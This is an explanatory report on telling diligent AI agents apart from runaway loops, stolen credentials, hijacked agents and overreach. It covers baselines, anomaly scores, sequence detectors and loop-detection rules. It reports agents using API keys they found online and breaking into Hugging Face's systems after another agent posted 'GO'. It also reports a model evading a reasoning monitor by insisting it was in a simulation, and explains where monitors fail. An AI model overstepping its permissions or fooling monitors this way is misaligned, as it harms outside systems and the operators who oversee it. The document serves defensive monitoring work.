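Anthropic also tested its monitors on the recorded incidents. The newest ones, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. Another set, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated that claim as true. An agent's explanation of its own actions is weak evidence if the agent may be rationalising. Mythos 5's upload of a package to a public package library was a clearer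 sign of trouble than anything it wrote about the upload.

### Comparing the traces

The table compares diligent work with a loop, a compromise and overreach. "New information per call" means how much a typical result adds to what the agent, or whoever controls it, already knew. The entries generalise from a few cases, so there will be exceptions.

| Feature | Diligent work | Runaway loop | Compromise | Overreach |
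|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request rate | Any, and high for teams of agents | Any, from a slow conversation to hundreds a minute | Any, up to 193 a second in the taxi company's case | Any, high enough to cause an outage at OpenAI |
| Repeated arguments | Some, mostly retries | Many, sometimes slightly reworded | Varies with what the attacker wants | Some, but with changes of approach |
| Error share | Usually modest | Very high if a tool keeps failing, near zero if agents are only talking | Varies, about a third in the taxi company's case | Can be high, as at Hugging Face |
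| New information per call | Fairly steady | Almost none | Often steady, but useful to the attacker | Uneven, with occasional breakthroughs |
| Breadth of targets | As wide as the task needs | Narrow | Often wide, but narrow if the thief only wants model access | Wider than the task allows |
| New destinations | Depends on the task | Few | Common when data is leaving | Common |
| Origin of the credential | The owner supplied it | The owner supplied it | A thief copied it, or an outsider is using it through a genuine session or app | The owner supplied it, or the agent found it |
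| Link to an assigned task | Yes | Yes, but the task has stalled | None for a stolen key, apparently normal for a hijacked agent | Yes, but the action goes beyond the task |

Request rate is not a reliable way to tell any pair apart. The taxi company's 193 requests a second would be extraordinary for a single agent, but Davies's attacker may have sent fewer than two a second. Anthropic's agents worked alone, so they could have done their damage at an ordinary rate.

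Repeated arguments and a lack of new information are the best signs of a loop. The wholesaler's stuck agent sent the same invoice 3,690 times and got almost no new information after the first few rejections, while the agents attacking Hugging Face tried other approaches when one failed. The share of failed requests would not distinguish these two cases, because most requests failed in both. It would also miss a loop in which two agents keep asking each other for clarification.

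Whether requests can be linked to an assigned task is the most useful feature for detecting a stolen key. Neither the taxi company nor Davies appears to have assigned any work that would explain the requests, and the taxi company could trace all of them to a login it had stopped using. Google could see the requests but not the taxi company's list of tasks, and two of Google's departments apparently disagreed about what the requests meant.

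A hijacked agent is harder to tell apart from a diligent one, because its task, credential and network address can all be genuine. When the coding assistant recommended the poisoned package, none of the features in the table would have set that recommendation apart from a good one. The breadth of targets became unusual only after the worm had started to spread. New destinations can give an earlier warning if an agent normally contacts a few fixed systems, but they are less useful for an agent that researches suppliers on the web, because it regularly visits unfamiliar sites.

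New destinations would have been much better evidence in the OpenAI and Anthropic tests where agents were supposed to have no internet access. A single successful connection to an outside site meant something was wrong with either the agent or the test. Where a credential came from also helps separate overreach from diligent work. An agent doing its job normally uses the keys its owner supplied, but OpenAI's agents used keys they had found online. This check fails if the owner has supplied a key that gives too much access. The operator then needs a written list of what the task permits, which Anthropic's agents did not have.

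Compromise and overreach can look identical to the victim. Hugging Face treated the break-in as an attack by an unknown outsider, which was reasonable given what it could see. An operator can often trace the activity to one of its own runs but may still struggle to determine who or what prompted the agent to act. One OpenAI agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that this was unauthorised. It went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it took as permission. If an outsider had posted the same message, the case would have been a hijacking, but every row of the table could have looked the same.

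## Behavioural baselines, and what bursty new work does to them

Security teams usually judge whether a high request rate or an unfamiliar destination is suspicious by comparing an account with its own past. A behavioural baseline is a statistical description of what an account, agent or group normally does. User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) is security monitoring that flags departures from such baselines. Security teams mostly apply it to employees, who tend to log in at similar hours and use the same few programs. Employees also rarely do a month's work overnight, while an agent might do so whenever somebody asks it to.

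### From events to a risk score

*Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete UEBA method for logins, based on work at the American bank Wells Fargo. The system collects events, each recording who asked for access to which service, from which device, when and with what result. It then attaches each event to an entity, such as a person, a device or an automated service. It summarises each entity's recent history, 14 days by default, using figures such as the number of services, the number of network addresses and the share of logins that succeeded.

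New activity can depart from that history in volume. The usual measure is the z-score, which expresses a count as a number of standard deviations above the average:

```
z = (count − average) / standard deviation
```

A common rule raises an alarm when z is above 3.

Activity can also be new in kind. The simplest test looks for first-seen pairs, such as an account and a service that have not appeared together during the window. A more gradual version scores how rare a value is:

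```
rarity = −log( (n + 1) / (N + K) )
```

Here n is the number of times the entity has used the value, N is its total number of events, and K is the number of different values. Suppose an agent has made 10,000 calls, choosing among five tools. With natural logarithms, a tool that received half the calls scores 0.7, and one the agent has never used scores 9.2.

An account's habits may have been strange all along, so the method also compares each account with others in the same role:

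```
peer score = (own value − group median) / (1.4826 × MAD + ε)
```

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between a member of the group and the group's median. The factor 1.4826 puts the result on the same scale as a z-score when the data follow a bell curve, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. One extreme member barely changes a median, so it has little effect on the comparison.

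The last step combines all these features into a risk score. Ghantasala and colleagues use an isolation forest, which splits the data at random, again and again, until each event stands alone. Unusual events separate from the rest after only a few splits:

```
risk score = 2^( −average number of splits / c )
```

The constant c is the expected number of splits for a sample of that size. Scores near 1 indicate anomalies, and the security team sets the alarm threshold based on how many alerts it can review.

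On the wholesaler's night of 4,000 requests, the diligent agent and the stuck one would get the same volume score. Novelty would not expose the stuck agent either, because it used the same tool on the same service all night, so only its failed corrections would stand out. The hijacked agent and the agent with the administrator's password would both create first-seen pairs, because the first contacted an outside address and the second logged in to an account it had never used.

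Ghantasala and colleagues tested a reduced version of their method on 30 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which included attacks by a team of testers. They scored each user's activity one day at a time. This version had a 73% chance of ranking a random attack day above a random ordinary day. Counting new destinations did slightly better, at 76%, and so did an isolation forest that used only basic counts. Only 60 of the 13,102 user-days were attack days, so these small differences could be due to chance, but the more elaborate method showed no advantage.

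The researchers also added artificial incidents to the records. One kind imitated a misconfigured program that made 50 to 150 failed logins at regular intervals, much like a small runaway loop. The risk score separated these incidents from ordinary activity almost perfectly, at 99% on the same measure. It reached only 70% for an intruder who used a stolen credential a few times from an unfamiliar computer, and 64% for occasional night-time intrusions. The accounts belonged to human users, for whom a hundred evenly spaced failures would be extraordinary, but an agent whose software retries automatically might produce that pattern while working normally.

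### What bursts do to the alarm limit

Suppose an agent averages 100 calls an hour. If calls arrive independently at a steady rate, the hourly counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. The standard deviation is then 10, and a three-sigma limit, set three standard deviations above the mean, is 130 calls. Ordinary activity would exceed it about once every 600 hours.

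Agents' calls don't arrive independently, because each result prompts the next call and a new task can set off hundreds. Burstiness is the tendency of events to come in clusters, so that their variance far exceeds their mean. If the variance is 50 times the mean, the same rule gives a much higher limit:

```
steady:  100 + 3 × √100         = 130
bursty:  100 + 3 × √(50 × 100)  ≈ 312
```

A team that kept the limit at 130 would get a false alarm in about a quarter of hours, or roughly six a day. That estimate assumes a negative binomial distribution, a standard choice for clustered counts. *FineServe* (2026), a study of traffic to language models, found that such a model was needed to reproduce how requests bunch over very short periods. Even at a limit of 312, about one ordinary hour in 70 would set off the alarm, because bursty counts have a longer tail than a bell curve.

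Raising the limit also hides real problems. A loop that makes 250 calls an hour would trip an alarm set at 130 but not one set at 312. The higher limit would still have flagged the wholesaler's diligent agent, which averaged 444 requests an hour.

A factor of 50 may even be too low for a single agent. An agent might make 430 calls an hour while it works, about the median pace that Zheng and colleagues measured, and none while it waits for a task. To average 100 calls an hour, it must be busy about 23% of the time. If it works in whole-hour blocks, the variance of its hourly count is about 330 times the mean, and the three-sigma limit is 645. Its count never exceeds 430, so the alarm would not go off even if the agent got stuck in a loop for a week.

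Adding up calls across agents gives a steadier total but makes unusual activity by any one agent harder to detect. A thousand such agents, working independently, would average 100,000 calls an hour, with an alarm limit of about 117,000. Roughly 50 of them would have to get stuck in the same hour to raise an alarm. The limit would be even higher if the agents all started work when the office opened.

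### How bursty are real agents?

Several studies published in 2026 indicate how uneven agent work is. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 121 million model calls from Microsoft's office products. The table sets its figures beside those for the commercial platform that Zheng and colleagues studied. The means are calculated from the published totals and averages.

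| Workload | Median requests per session | Mean | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft research agent | 13 | 25 | 160 |
| Microsoft chat assistant | 3 | 6 | 52 |
| Platform studied by Zheng and colleagues | 2 | 12 | 250 |

On the commercial platform, one session in a hundred made at least 125 times as many requests as the median session. Coding agents run longer on average. *TraceLab* (2026) collected records from two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The totals Zheng and colleagues list for it give an average of about 83 requests per session.

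The gaps between events are uneven too. Zheng and colleagues measured the time between successive tasks that a person started in the same session. The median was 82 seconds and the 99th percentile was just over eight hours, about 350 times as long. With Poisson arrivals, it would be about 6.6 times as long. While agents worked through tool calls on their own, the 90th-percentile gap was 6.2 times the median. A Poisson process would give 3.3, so some agents look bursty even in the middle of a task.

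Part of this spread comes from combining sessions that run at different speeds. The same problem affects *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It pooled 545,833 gaps between posts by the 100 most active agents and firmly rejected Poisson timing. But the pooled gaps would also fail that test if each agent posted at random times at its own steady rate. A baseline has to describe a single agent, and the pooled result is weak evidence about any one of them.

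Long idle periods also contribute to burstiness. In 24-hour records from three products, *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* found that sessions spent far more time idle than executing. For Microsoft's research agent, Arya and colleagues calculated that the model ran for only 5.6% of the time the system would have to keep a session's working data ready for reuse. An average over the whole period would be a poor guide to what such an agent does when it is busy.

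No baseline could anticipate the largest legitimate bursts. In September 2026, Live Science reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had worked for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. At the median pace on Zheng and colleagues' platform, that many agents would make about 1,200 requests a second, compared with 193 a second by the thief who used the Polish taxi company's account.

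### New agents, shared keys and changing models

A 14-day window is useful only for an agent or task that lasts 14 days. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, 99% of the tasks that people started ended within 25 minutes. If a company creates an agent for one task and then deletes it, the agent will be gone before it has a baseline. This is the cold start problem, where a new agent or task has too little history to compare with.

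A novelty test that flags first-seen pairs would flag a new agent's entire first day, because the agent has no history. Ghantasala and colleagues suppress the test until an entity has some minimum history. This avoids many false alarms, but it also removes the most useful sign of theft while the agent's normal behaviour is still unknown.

A company could instead keep a baseline for the credential, which usually lasts longer than the agent. This works if only one agent uses the credential. If an invoice agent, a nightly report and three developers share a key, their combined history doesn't describe any of them, and a thief's requests may fall well within the range of that history.

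Model providers face a harder version of this problem. *SMetric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied two hours of coding-agent traffic at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. The requests carried no session identifier, and an intermediary can also hide where a request came from, so the researchers had to reconstruct the sessions afterwards. The busiest quarter of sessions used more than 80% of the tokens, so a provider that attaches requests to the wrong session could easily mix up a very heavy one and a very light one.

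Normal behaviour also changes. After an operator switches to a new model, the agent might make twice as many calls or try several approaches at once, and the old baseline would then flag every run. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) followed 6.12 billion requests to a service that hosts thousands of models. Over the year, inputs became longer and outputs shorter, and the number of models in use on a given day rose from fewer than 100 to more than 400 before falling back. Because of these changes, a baseline from the first month would have matched the last month poorly.

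A change in record-keeping can look like a change in activity. *AgentLogs* (2026), a collection of records from GitHub's cloud coding agent, contains a huge spike in sessions between 24 November and 8 December 2025. Requests for code review account for 35,080 of the 54,299 sessions in those two weeks and are rare at other times. GitHub probably logged review requests as agent sessions for a brief period. If so, a detector tracking the number of sessions would have reported a surge in agent activity that never happened.

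A runaway loop can become part of the baseline. In one story, which is poorly supported but useful as an example, two agents kept asking each other for help for 11 days. By the end, the loop would fill 11 of the 14 days in the window. Using medians would not help, because they resist contamination only while it affects less than half of the data. The loop would then look normal, and the first quiet day after the team fixed it would look anomalous.

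Ghantasala and colleagues deal with this by leaving flagged events out of the baseline until someone has reviewed them. This protects the baseline from loops that the detector has flagged, but a slow loop that never raises an alarm is still added to it.

### Better comparisons

One remedy is to compare a run with other runs of the same task type. An invoice-matching run should resemble previous invoice-matching runs, whichever agent or key carried them out, so a new agent doesn't need a history of its own. But the choice of group matters. In the Los Alamos test, removing the peer scores raised the detector's ranking figure from 73% to 77%. The laboratory's data did not include job roles, so the researchers grouped users by activity level, which may explain why the peer scores didn't help.

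Peer scores also work poorly when a few sessions are very heavy. On the platform studied by Zheng and colleagues, the median session made two requests and one session in 20 made at least 76. If the MAD were 2, one ordinary session in 20 would have a peer score of 25 or more, while a common alarm limit is 3. A limit set at the 99th percentile would flag fewer sessions, but by definition it still flags 1% of them, which on this platform would be about 680 a day even if nothing was wrong.

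For an agent with little history, Ghantasala and colleagues blend its own average with that of its group, a method known as shrinkage:

```
adjusted average = n/(n + κ) × own average + κ/(n + κ) × group average
```

The number n measures how much history the agent has, and κ sets how much it needs before its own average outweighs the group's. Ghantasala and colleagues count events, which is reasonable for people's logins. But with κ set to 100, the wholesaler's 4,000 requests would give the agent's own average 98% of the weight after a single night. Counting runs would be better, since with κ set to 10 runs, that night would give it only 9%. Even then, if no agent in the group has ever cleared a large backlog, the first to try will still look strange, because shrinkage only draws on what the group has already done.

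An operator can also declare the work in advance. The wholesaler could state that the agent will process 3,700 invoices, look up each one no more than twice and contact only the accounting service. A monitor could then allow 4,000 look-ups spread across the backlog but flag 3,690 corrections of the same invoice. Ghantasala and colleagues include a similar step, which filters out expected events such as a quarter-end batch job or a planned migration. They could not test it on the Los Alamos data, which contain no such information.

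Declaring a plan requires knowing what the work will involve, and nobody knows that for open-ended research. A broad plan can also make too much activity seem acceptable, as when OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym test continue on 27 June.

### Learning the order of the calls

Baselines can describe the order of an agent's actions instead of their number. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector from researchers at the National University of Singapore and Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. The detector is designed to work from a gateway that records each tool call, its input and its result, so it does not need access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

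TraceAegis uses past runs to work out which tools come before which, and arranges them in levels. Tools that appear in either order share a level. It uses the levels to divide each run into short units, and a language model turns similar units into a general rule. In a clinic, for example, reports of knee or arm pain may lead to an orthopaedic referral. When a new run arrives, TraceAegis first checks whether its units have appeared before, then whether the conditions in the rules hold. A referral to an ear, nose and throat specialist for foot pain would pass the first check because the order of the tools is familiar, but fail the second because the specialist doesn't match the symptom.

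The researchers built two test agents, one that directed patients to clinic departments and one that submitted purchase requests. Each had 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs followed an unfamiliar sequence, and half followed a familiar one that made no sense in context. With the DeepSeek-V3 model, TraceAegis caught 96% of the clinic agent's abnormal runs, with 97% precision. The model alone caught 78%, with 94% precision. In the purchasing test, TraceAegis raised the share caught from 76% to 93%, while precision fell from 95% to 93%.

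Removing the levels from a version that used the GPT-OSS-120B model cut precision in the clinic test from 93% to 44%. Results also varied with the model, and precision was only 72% with the smallest one, Gemma-3-27B. In a separate exercise at a technology company, testers tampered with the sequence of steps in an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities, and TraceAegis caught 132 of the 140 altered runs.

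Precision would be lower in normal use. The figures are consistent with a test in which half of the runs were abnormal, and they imply that TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 3% of the clinic's normal runs. If only 2% of runs were abnormal, precision would fall from 97% to about 37%.

Both test agents followed fixed procedures, and their normal runs averaged five and nine calls. An agent that writes software or investigates an unfamiliar problem rarely repeats the same sequence, so TraceAegis would probably flag many of its runs as unfamiliar. It might also miss an agent that repeats a normal unit, such as "look up the invoice, then submit a correction", thousands of times, because checking whether the unit has appeared before does not reveal how often it is being repeated. Contaminated history is a particular risk because new runs can add relationships between tools but never remove those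 TraceAegis has already learned.

### The behavioural twin

A baseline can only separate activities that differ in something it measures. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, put this in a simple formal argument. They divide what an observer can see of a program into its behaviour, such as the processes it starts and the timing of its connections, and its identity, such as the name of the software or of the service it contacts. Two programs are behavioural twins if their behaviour is the same and their identities differ:

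```
if  behaviour(a) = behaviour(b)
then  detector(behaviour(a)) = detector(behaviour(b))
```

If an agent and an ordinary script behave identically, a detector that uses only behaviour has to flag both or neither.

In November 2026, Canale and Soulis tested this on a Windows laptop. They wrote artificial agents that contacted a real AI service every few seconds and sent harmless commands to a shell, a program that runs typed instructions. They made twins of three agents by running the same scripts against another kind of service, such as the public index of Python packages. The full test used 12 agents and nine harmless workloads, which included the three twins and some everyday programming tasks.

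Two simple behavioural rules flagged any program that had an internet connection and was also running a shell. One caught nine of the 12 agents with 69% precision, and the other caught ten with 71%. Both wrongly flagged all three twins and a routine software installation. The researchers' own tool, Agent Detector, also checks whether the remote service belongs to an AI provider. It flagged none of the harmless workloads and found every agent in most of the five repetitions.

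Canale and Soulis acknowledge reasons to discount that perfect score somewhat. They had corrected the tool after seeing its mistakes on some of the same cases, and it scanned each agent within seconds of starting. When they scanned an intermittent agent 40 times at random moments, the tool detected it 15 times. It also missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary. The experiment is too small to rank detectors, but it shows how easily two simple rules can misclassify a script as an agent.

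Canale and Soulis wanted to find unauthorised agents, but their argument also applies to telling diligent agents from hijacked ones. If a hijacked agent reads suppliers' records in the same order and at the same pace as a diligent one, a baseline built on order and pace cannot distinguish them. The monitor would need other information, such as where the data went or whether the task called for it. The wholesaler's diligent and stuck agents, by contrast, look the same only if the monitor counts requests without checking which invoices they concern.

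Better behavioural detectors may still be possible. Canale and Soulis suggest looking at how closely each command follows the end of a model's reply, which could separate an agent from a script with a similar rhythm. An attacker could imitate some signs of this kind. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about detecting AI systems that have escaped human control. Their *Signals in the Noise* lists 12 observable signs and rates only one, continuous activity at an inhuman pace, as having low value, because it is easy to mimic.

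### A proposed format, and what vendors claim

Each UEBA product describes behaviour in its own way, which makes it hard for two companies to compare records of the same agent. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format. Sharif, who works at CyberSecAI, published the first version in April and a revision in August. The document is an individual submission in the form of an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after at most six months. It is not a standard, although it uses the formal "MUST" and "SHOULD" of one.

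Under the proposal, the software running an agent would sign a record of each action. Each record would carry a sequence number and a digital fingerprint of the previous record, so missing or altered records would be noticeable. Every agent would have its own identity, which would solve the problem of shared keys for companies that adopted the system. A change of model or code would also produce a signed record, so a sudden change in behaviour would be more suspicious if no such record preceded it.

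Sharif would keep two baselines for each agent, one over the last 24 hours and one over the last 90 days. The shorter one can adapt quickly, while a growing difference between the two could reveal an attacker who is gradually changing the agent's behaviour. An 11-day loop would fill the shorter baseline within a day but only 12% of the longer one, so an alarm based on the difference could catch a loop that already looks normal against the shorter baseline.

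The April version of Sharif's draft is weak on new work. It gives each event a deviation score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the largest deviation seen during the baseline period. A diligent agent that doubled its previous record and a thief who exceeded it a thousandfold would therefore both get the maximum for request rate. The score also takes into account the type of action, the choice of tool and a comparison with peers, but the draft leaves the weights to whoever builds the system. The draft includes worked examples but no test results.

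Companies that sell security software have an interest in making the problem look large. CyberSecAI claims in the draft that agents produce events at ten to a thousand times the rate of human users, but presents no measurements. Canale and Soulis cite another vendor's claim that security teams see only about a third of the AI in use at their organisations. That figure comes from the vendor's study of its own customers, so it may not apply elsewhere. But if it is roughly right, most agents have no baseline because nobody is recording them. Ghantasala and colleagues have applied for a patent on their method, but they are more restrained than either vendor and state that they have not shown it to detect attacks better than existing approaches.

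### Unusual or harmful?

Sommer and Paxson set out the classic objection to anomaly detection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), arguing that a system trained on normal activity finds unusual activity, which is not necessarily harmful. Intrusion detection is also harder than many other uses of machine learning because attacks are rare, mistakes have serious consequences, and the people who receive an alert need to know what it means. Agents add to the difficulty because companies often use them for work that nobody has done before.

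Ghantasala and colleagues respond by having experts examine unusual events and write rules that name the likely cause, such as password guessing or a misconfigured program. A second model then learns from those labels. On artificial incidents that the researchers assumed the detector had already found, this model scored 0.88 out of 1 on a combined measure of precision and recall. The labels helped much less with new kinds of problem. When the researchers withheld one category at a time from training, the model dismissed 60% of the password-guessing attacks and 83% of the slow intrusions as expected activity.

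Another response is to use anomaly detection only where normal behaviour varies little. If a clinic's agent always looks up symptoms before choosing a department, a run that reverses the steps is probably worth checking. Tests of TraceAegis support this for short, fixed procedures. An operator could also apply this to one part of a less predictable agent, for example by allowing any number of web searches but flagging any new destination for customer data.

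The objection has less force for runaway loops than for attacks. An operator can decide that 15,000 calls an hour to a billing database, as in the case Mandiant investigated, deserve a look without first establishing an intruder's intentions. Asking the owner might settle the matter, even if the work turns out to be legitimate. For a compromise, an unusual number is only the start of an investigation.

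Harmful activity can also fall within an agent's normal behaviour, as with the coding assistant that recommended a poisoned package. Sharif concedes that AEBA cannot detect a malicious agent that always stays within its baseline. Bollinger and colleagues report that the specialists they interviewed consistently endorsed "over-thoroughness", meaning that a system does far more than its task requires, as a warning sign. But that description might fit an agent that checks 300 mismatched invoices a second time as well as one that rewrites the closed accounts to make them match.

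## Rules that detect repetition

The wholesaler's diligent agent and its stuck one made the same number of requests, but nearly all of the stuck agent's were about a single invoice. A stuck detector is a fixed rule that flags repeated actions, results or errors within a run. It needs no history of the agent or its peers, so it works on an agent's first day. It can also use very little computation. For example, the detector in *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) uses facts that the harness already records and makes no model calls.

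### From a call to a count

A detector for stuck agents first has to check whether two tool calls are the same. It may normalise each call by removing differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces or the order of the arguments. It then turns the tool's name, the arguments and often the result into a hash, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical inputs and almost certainly different otherwise. Comparing fingerprints is fast even if the results are long files or images.

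The source file *loop_detection.go*, from a coding agent called Crush, shows how little code this takes. In simplified form:

```
for each of the last 10 steps:
    fingerprint = hash(name, arguments and result of every call in the step)
    add 1 to the count for that fingerprint
raise an alarm if any count is above 5
```

A step is one model reply and any tool calls it requests. The alarm can't go off before the tenth step, but only six of the ten steps have to match, so it can catch a loop that the agent occasionally interrupts. Crush hashes the arguments exactly as it receives them, so an extra space produces a different hash.

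OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, has five rules and switches them on by default. They flag:

- the same action with the same result four times
- the same action ending in an error three times
- three messages in a row from the agent with no progress or reply from the user
- two action-result pairs that alternate for six cycles
- repeated errors caused by a history that is too long for the model

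The comparison also includes the agent's explanation of what it is doing.

OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to models from many companies, offers a detector for repeated tool calls that is off by default. For each tool, it counts how often the model receives a result and then calls the tool again with the same arguments. Changing the arguments resets the count, but calling other tools in between does not. The content of the results does not affect the count. Developers choose how high the count must be before the software blocks the call, hands the next turn to a stronger model or stops the run.

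### One trace, three answers

Suppose the wholesaler's agent has submitted a correction and wants to know whether it has gone through. It keeps checking the status and rereading the invoice:

```
1  check_status(correction 88)  →  pending
2  read_invoice(1042)           →  text of the invoice
3  check_status(correction 88)  →  pending
4  read_invoice(1042)           →  same text
   ... and so on
```

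OpenRouter's detector would stop this run at call 7 if a developer had set it to stop at the fourth identical call to any tool. OpenHands would flag the run at call 12, when the sixth cycle ends, provided the agent explains its steps in the same words each time. Crush would never flag it, because any ten consecutive steps contain only five of each call and Crush requires more than five.

The table gives the call at which each detector would first raise an alarm on this trace and on three variations, assuming one call per reply.

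| What the agent does | OpenHands | Crush | OpenRouter, set to four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between two calls, with the same two results | 12 | Never | 7 |
| Checks the status, and the answer is always "pending" | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Checks the status, and the answer is a new place in the queue | Never | Never | 4 |
| Rewords the correction each time and gets the same error | Never | Never | Never |

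All three detectors miss the runaway loop in the last row, which kept the wholesaler's agent busy all night. OpenRouter's detector would stop the activity in the third row, even though it could easily be diligent work, since the correction is moving up the queue.

Other developers have chosen different thresholds. AG2's *LoopDetector*, part of a framework for building agents, warns after three identical calls in a row. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) sends the model a reminder after five, and ends the run after eight if they have all failed in the same way. Both would miss the alternating trace because they count only consecutive identical calls.

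### How often agents repeat a call

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, give a precise definition of a repeat. Let a be the agent's tool call at step t, o the result and κ the normalising step:

```
x(t) = ( κ(a(t)), o(t) )
step t is a repeat  if  x(t) = x(i)  for some earlier step i
```

A run counts as looping if it contains at least one repeat, even if the two calls are far apart. The published rules are all much stricter. The loop rate is therefore the share of runs with any repeat, not the rate of runaway loops. None of these loops could have run away, because the test harness allowed only 30 rounds per run.

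The researchers, most of them at Google, tested agents on 300 tasks from CodeGym, which turns programming problems into puzzles that an agent solves through tool calls. They ran each model with its full history and again with a harness that replaced older material with a summary.

| Model | Loop rate, full history | Loop rate, summarised history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
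| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% |

Summaries probably cause loops by leaving out what the agent has already done. Deleting the record of Qwen3-8B's latest call from its history raised the chance that it would make the same call next from 3.3% to 48.8%. But the harness summarised the history once it exceeded 4,096 tokens (1,400 for Gemini), far less than working agents usually keep, so the right-hand column may overstate the problem in ordinary use.

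A single repeat would be a poor trigger for an alarm. The percentages for Gemini 3.1 Pro with summaries imply that 103 of the 300 runs looped and 49 of those failed, while 23 of the other 197 failed. Such an alarm would have caught 68% of the failures (recall), but only 48% of the runs it flagged would have been failures (precision).

Chen and colleagues also tried ending a Qwen3-8B run as soon as a detector for stuck runs fired. The average run became 13% shorter, but the share of tasks solved fell from 25.1% to 21.7%. The difference is only about ten tasks out of 300, so some of it may be chance, but it suggests that some of the stopped runs would have recovered. Refusing to carry out repeated calls saved no tokens, and Qwen3-8B still proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the block.

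DeLoop is a training method that takes a repeated call and the next non-repeating call from the same run, and trains the model to prefer the second. It cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1% and left its success rate almost unchanged. Qwen3-32B solved 44.8% of tasks after training, up from 37.7%.

Government AI institutes also measured repetition in a joint exercise reported in January 2026. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, counted attempts in which an agent made the same call with the same arguments for at least three turns in a row. This happened in 12.4% of attempts by an open model the report calls Model F, and in 28.9% by another, Model E. Each model attempted 119 tasks ten times each. The tasks came from the Cybench and Intercode test sets and were hacking puzzles with a hidden flag to find.

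This kind of repetition doesn't prove that an agent is stuck, though the report treats it as proof. In the report's own example, the agent typed "HEAD NORTH" into a program three times, which might be a sensible way to walk north through a text game. The rule doesn't compare results, so it can't show whether the agent was making progress. Model E also tended to solve more tasks than Model F, despite repeating itself more than twice as often.

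None of these rates would apply to an invoice agent. Even for a single model, Qwen3-8B, the loop rate was 22.4% on a set of web research questions and 96.5% on simulated science experiments, although the two tests defined repeats slightly differently.

### When repetition is part of the job

Many ordinary tasks require an agent to repeat a call. An agent may poll a long job (check at intervals whether it has finished), fetch a long list one page at a time, or run the same tests after every edit to a program. Chen and colleagues found that 29.9% of Qwen3-8B's repeated calls returned a new result, and a detector that ignores results would still count those calls as repeats.

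Paging through a list doesn't count as repetition if each request names its starting point, because the arguments change. Some tools instead store the agent's position in the list, so every request for the next page is identical. OpenRouter's detector would count those requests as repeats, but Crush and OpenHands would not, because each request returns a different page.

Repeated tests are harder to judge, because an agent might make ten sensible edits before a test passes and see the same failure message each time. A detector that counts only consecutive calls would not count these tests as repetition because edits separate them, while OpenRouter's would count every test. The detector in *Same Model, Different Harness* considers edits in a related case, as it can flag an agent that keeps rereading the same material without changing anything.

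Comparing results does not show whether a polling agent is stuck if every result is "pending". In the forum post *Bug*, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, describes an agent that kept checking on a finished command because the status tool kept returning "RUNNING". The agent continued until the user cancelled the run. An agent waiting for a slow but healthy command would leave the same record. To tell the two apart, a detector would need the command's expected duration or another way to check whether it was still running.

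A repeated call that returns something new does not guarantee progress either. In the CodeGym runs with a full history, tasks with such a call had twice the odds of failure as tasks without one.

### Reported false alarms

Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have reported several kinds of false alarm. In *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a user asked for the internet address 2001:db8::1 in binary. The correct answer has 128 digits, including 98 zeros in a row. Cursor's detector, which was checking the text of the reply, stopped the agent partway through the zeros. Cursor's staff agreed that this looked like a false positive and suggested putting the digits in a code block, which worked. OpenRouter also checks for a phrase that repeats at the end of a reply, so it might produce the same false positive.

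Browser work has caused more trouble. *Too aggressive loop detection* begins with an agent that was flagged after it kept trying to click a button off the edge of the page. The user thought the agent's workarounds were sensible, and Cursor's staff called the alarm a known issue. Another user couldn't get an agent to test new tools because the detector always interrupted, even when the agent was calling different ones. A third defended the detector as a safety brake, since failed clicks can use up a lot of tokens. The repeated clicks on the off-screen button could count as diligent work or a loop, depending on whether the agent was about to try scrolling.

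In *How to disable loop detection?*, Cursor stopped an agent that was pressing arrow keys to play a browser game and taking a screenshot after each move. Cursor staff accepted that this was valid behaviour. *Browser_subagent getting stuck in a screenshot loop on static pages* describes a different agent that made similar calls but was stuck in a real loop, taking repeated screenshots of a page that never changed. Comparing the screenshots would distinguish the two cases. Crush includes images in its fingerprint, but a clock or an animation on the page would make every screenshot look new.

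Cursor may also have put too much weight on the agent's explanations. *False positive loop detection when using custom model (qwen3-coder-plus)* reports that a model wrote nearly the same sentence before each group of calls, although the calls read different files. The user told the model to vary its comments so that Cursor would not mistake them for a loop. By contrast, OpenHands requires the explanation to match as well as the action, so an agent that rewords its reasoning could repeat the same call without triggering the rule.

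*Long-running shell commands incorrectly trigger loop detection*, by LyalinDotCom, describes a false alarm in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The program warned of a potential loop during a single slow text search of a large codebase, although nothing had repeated.

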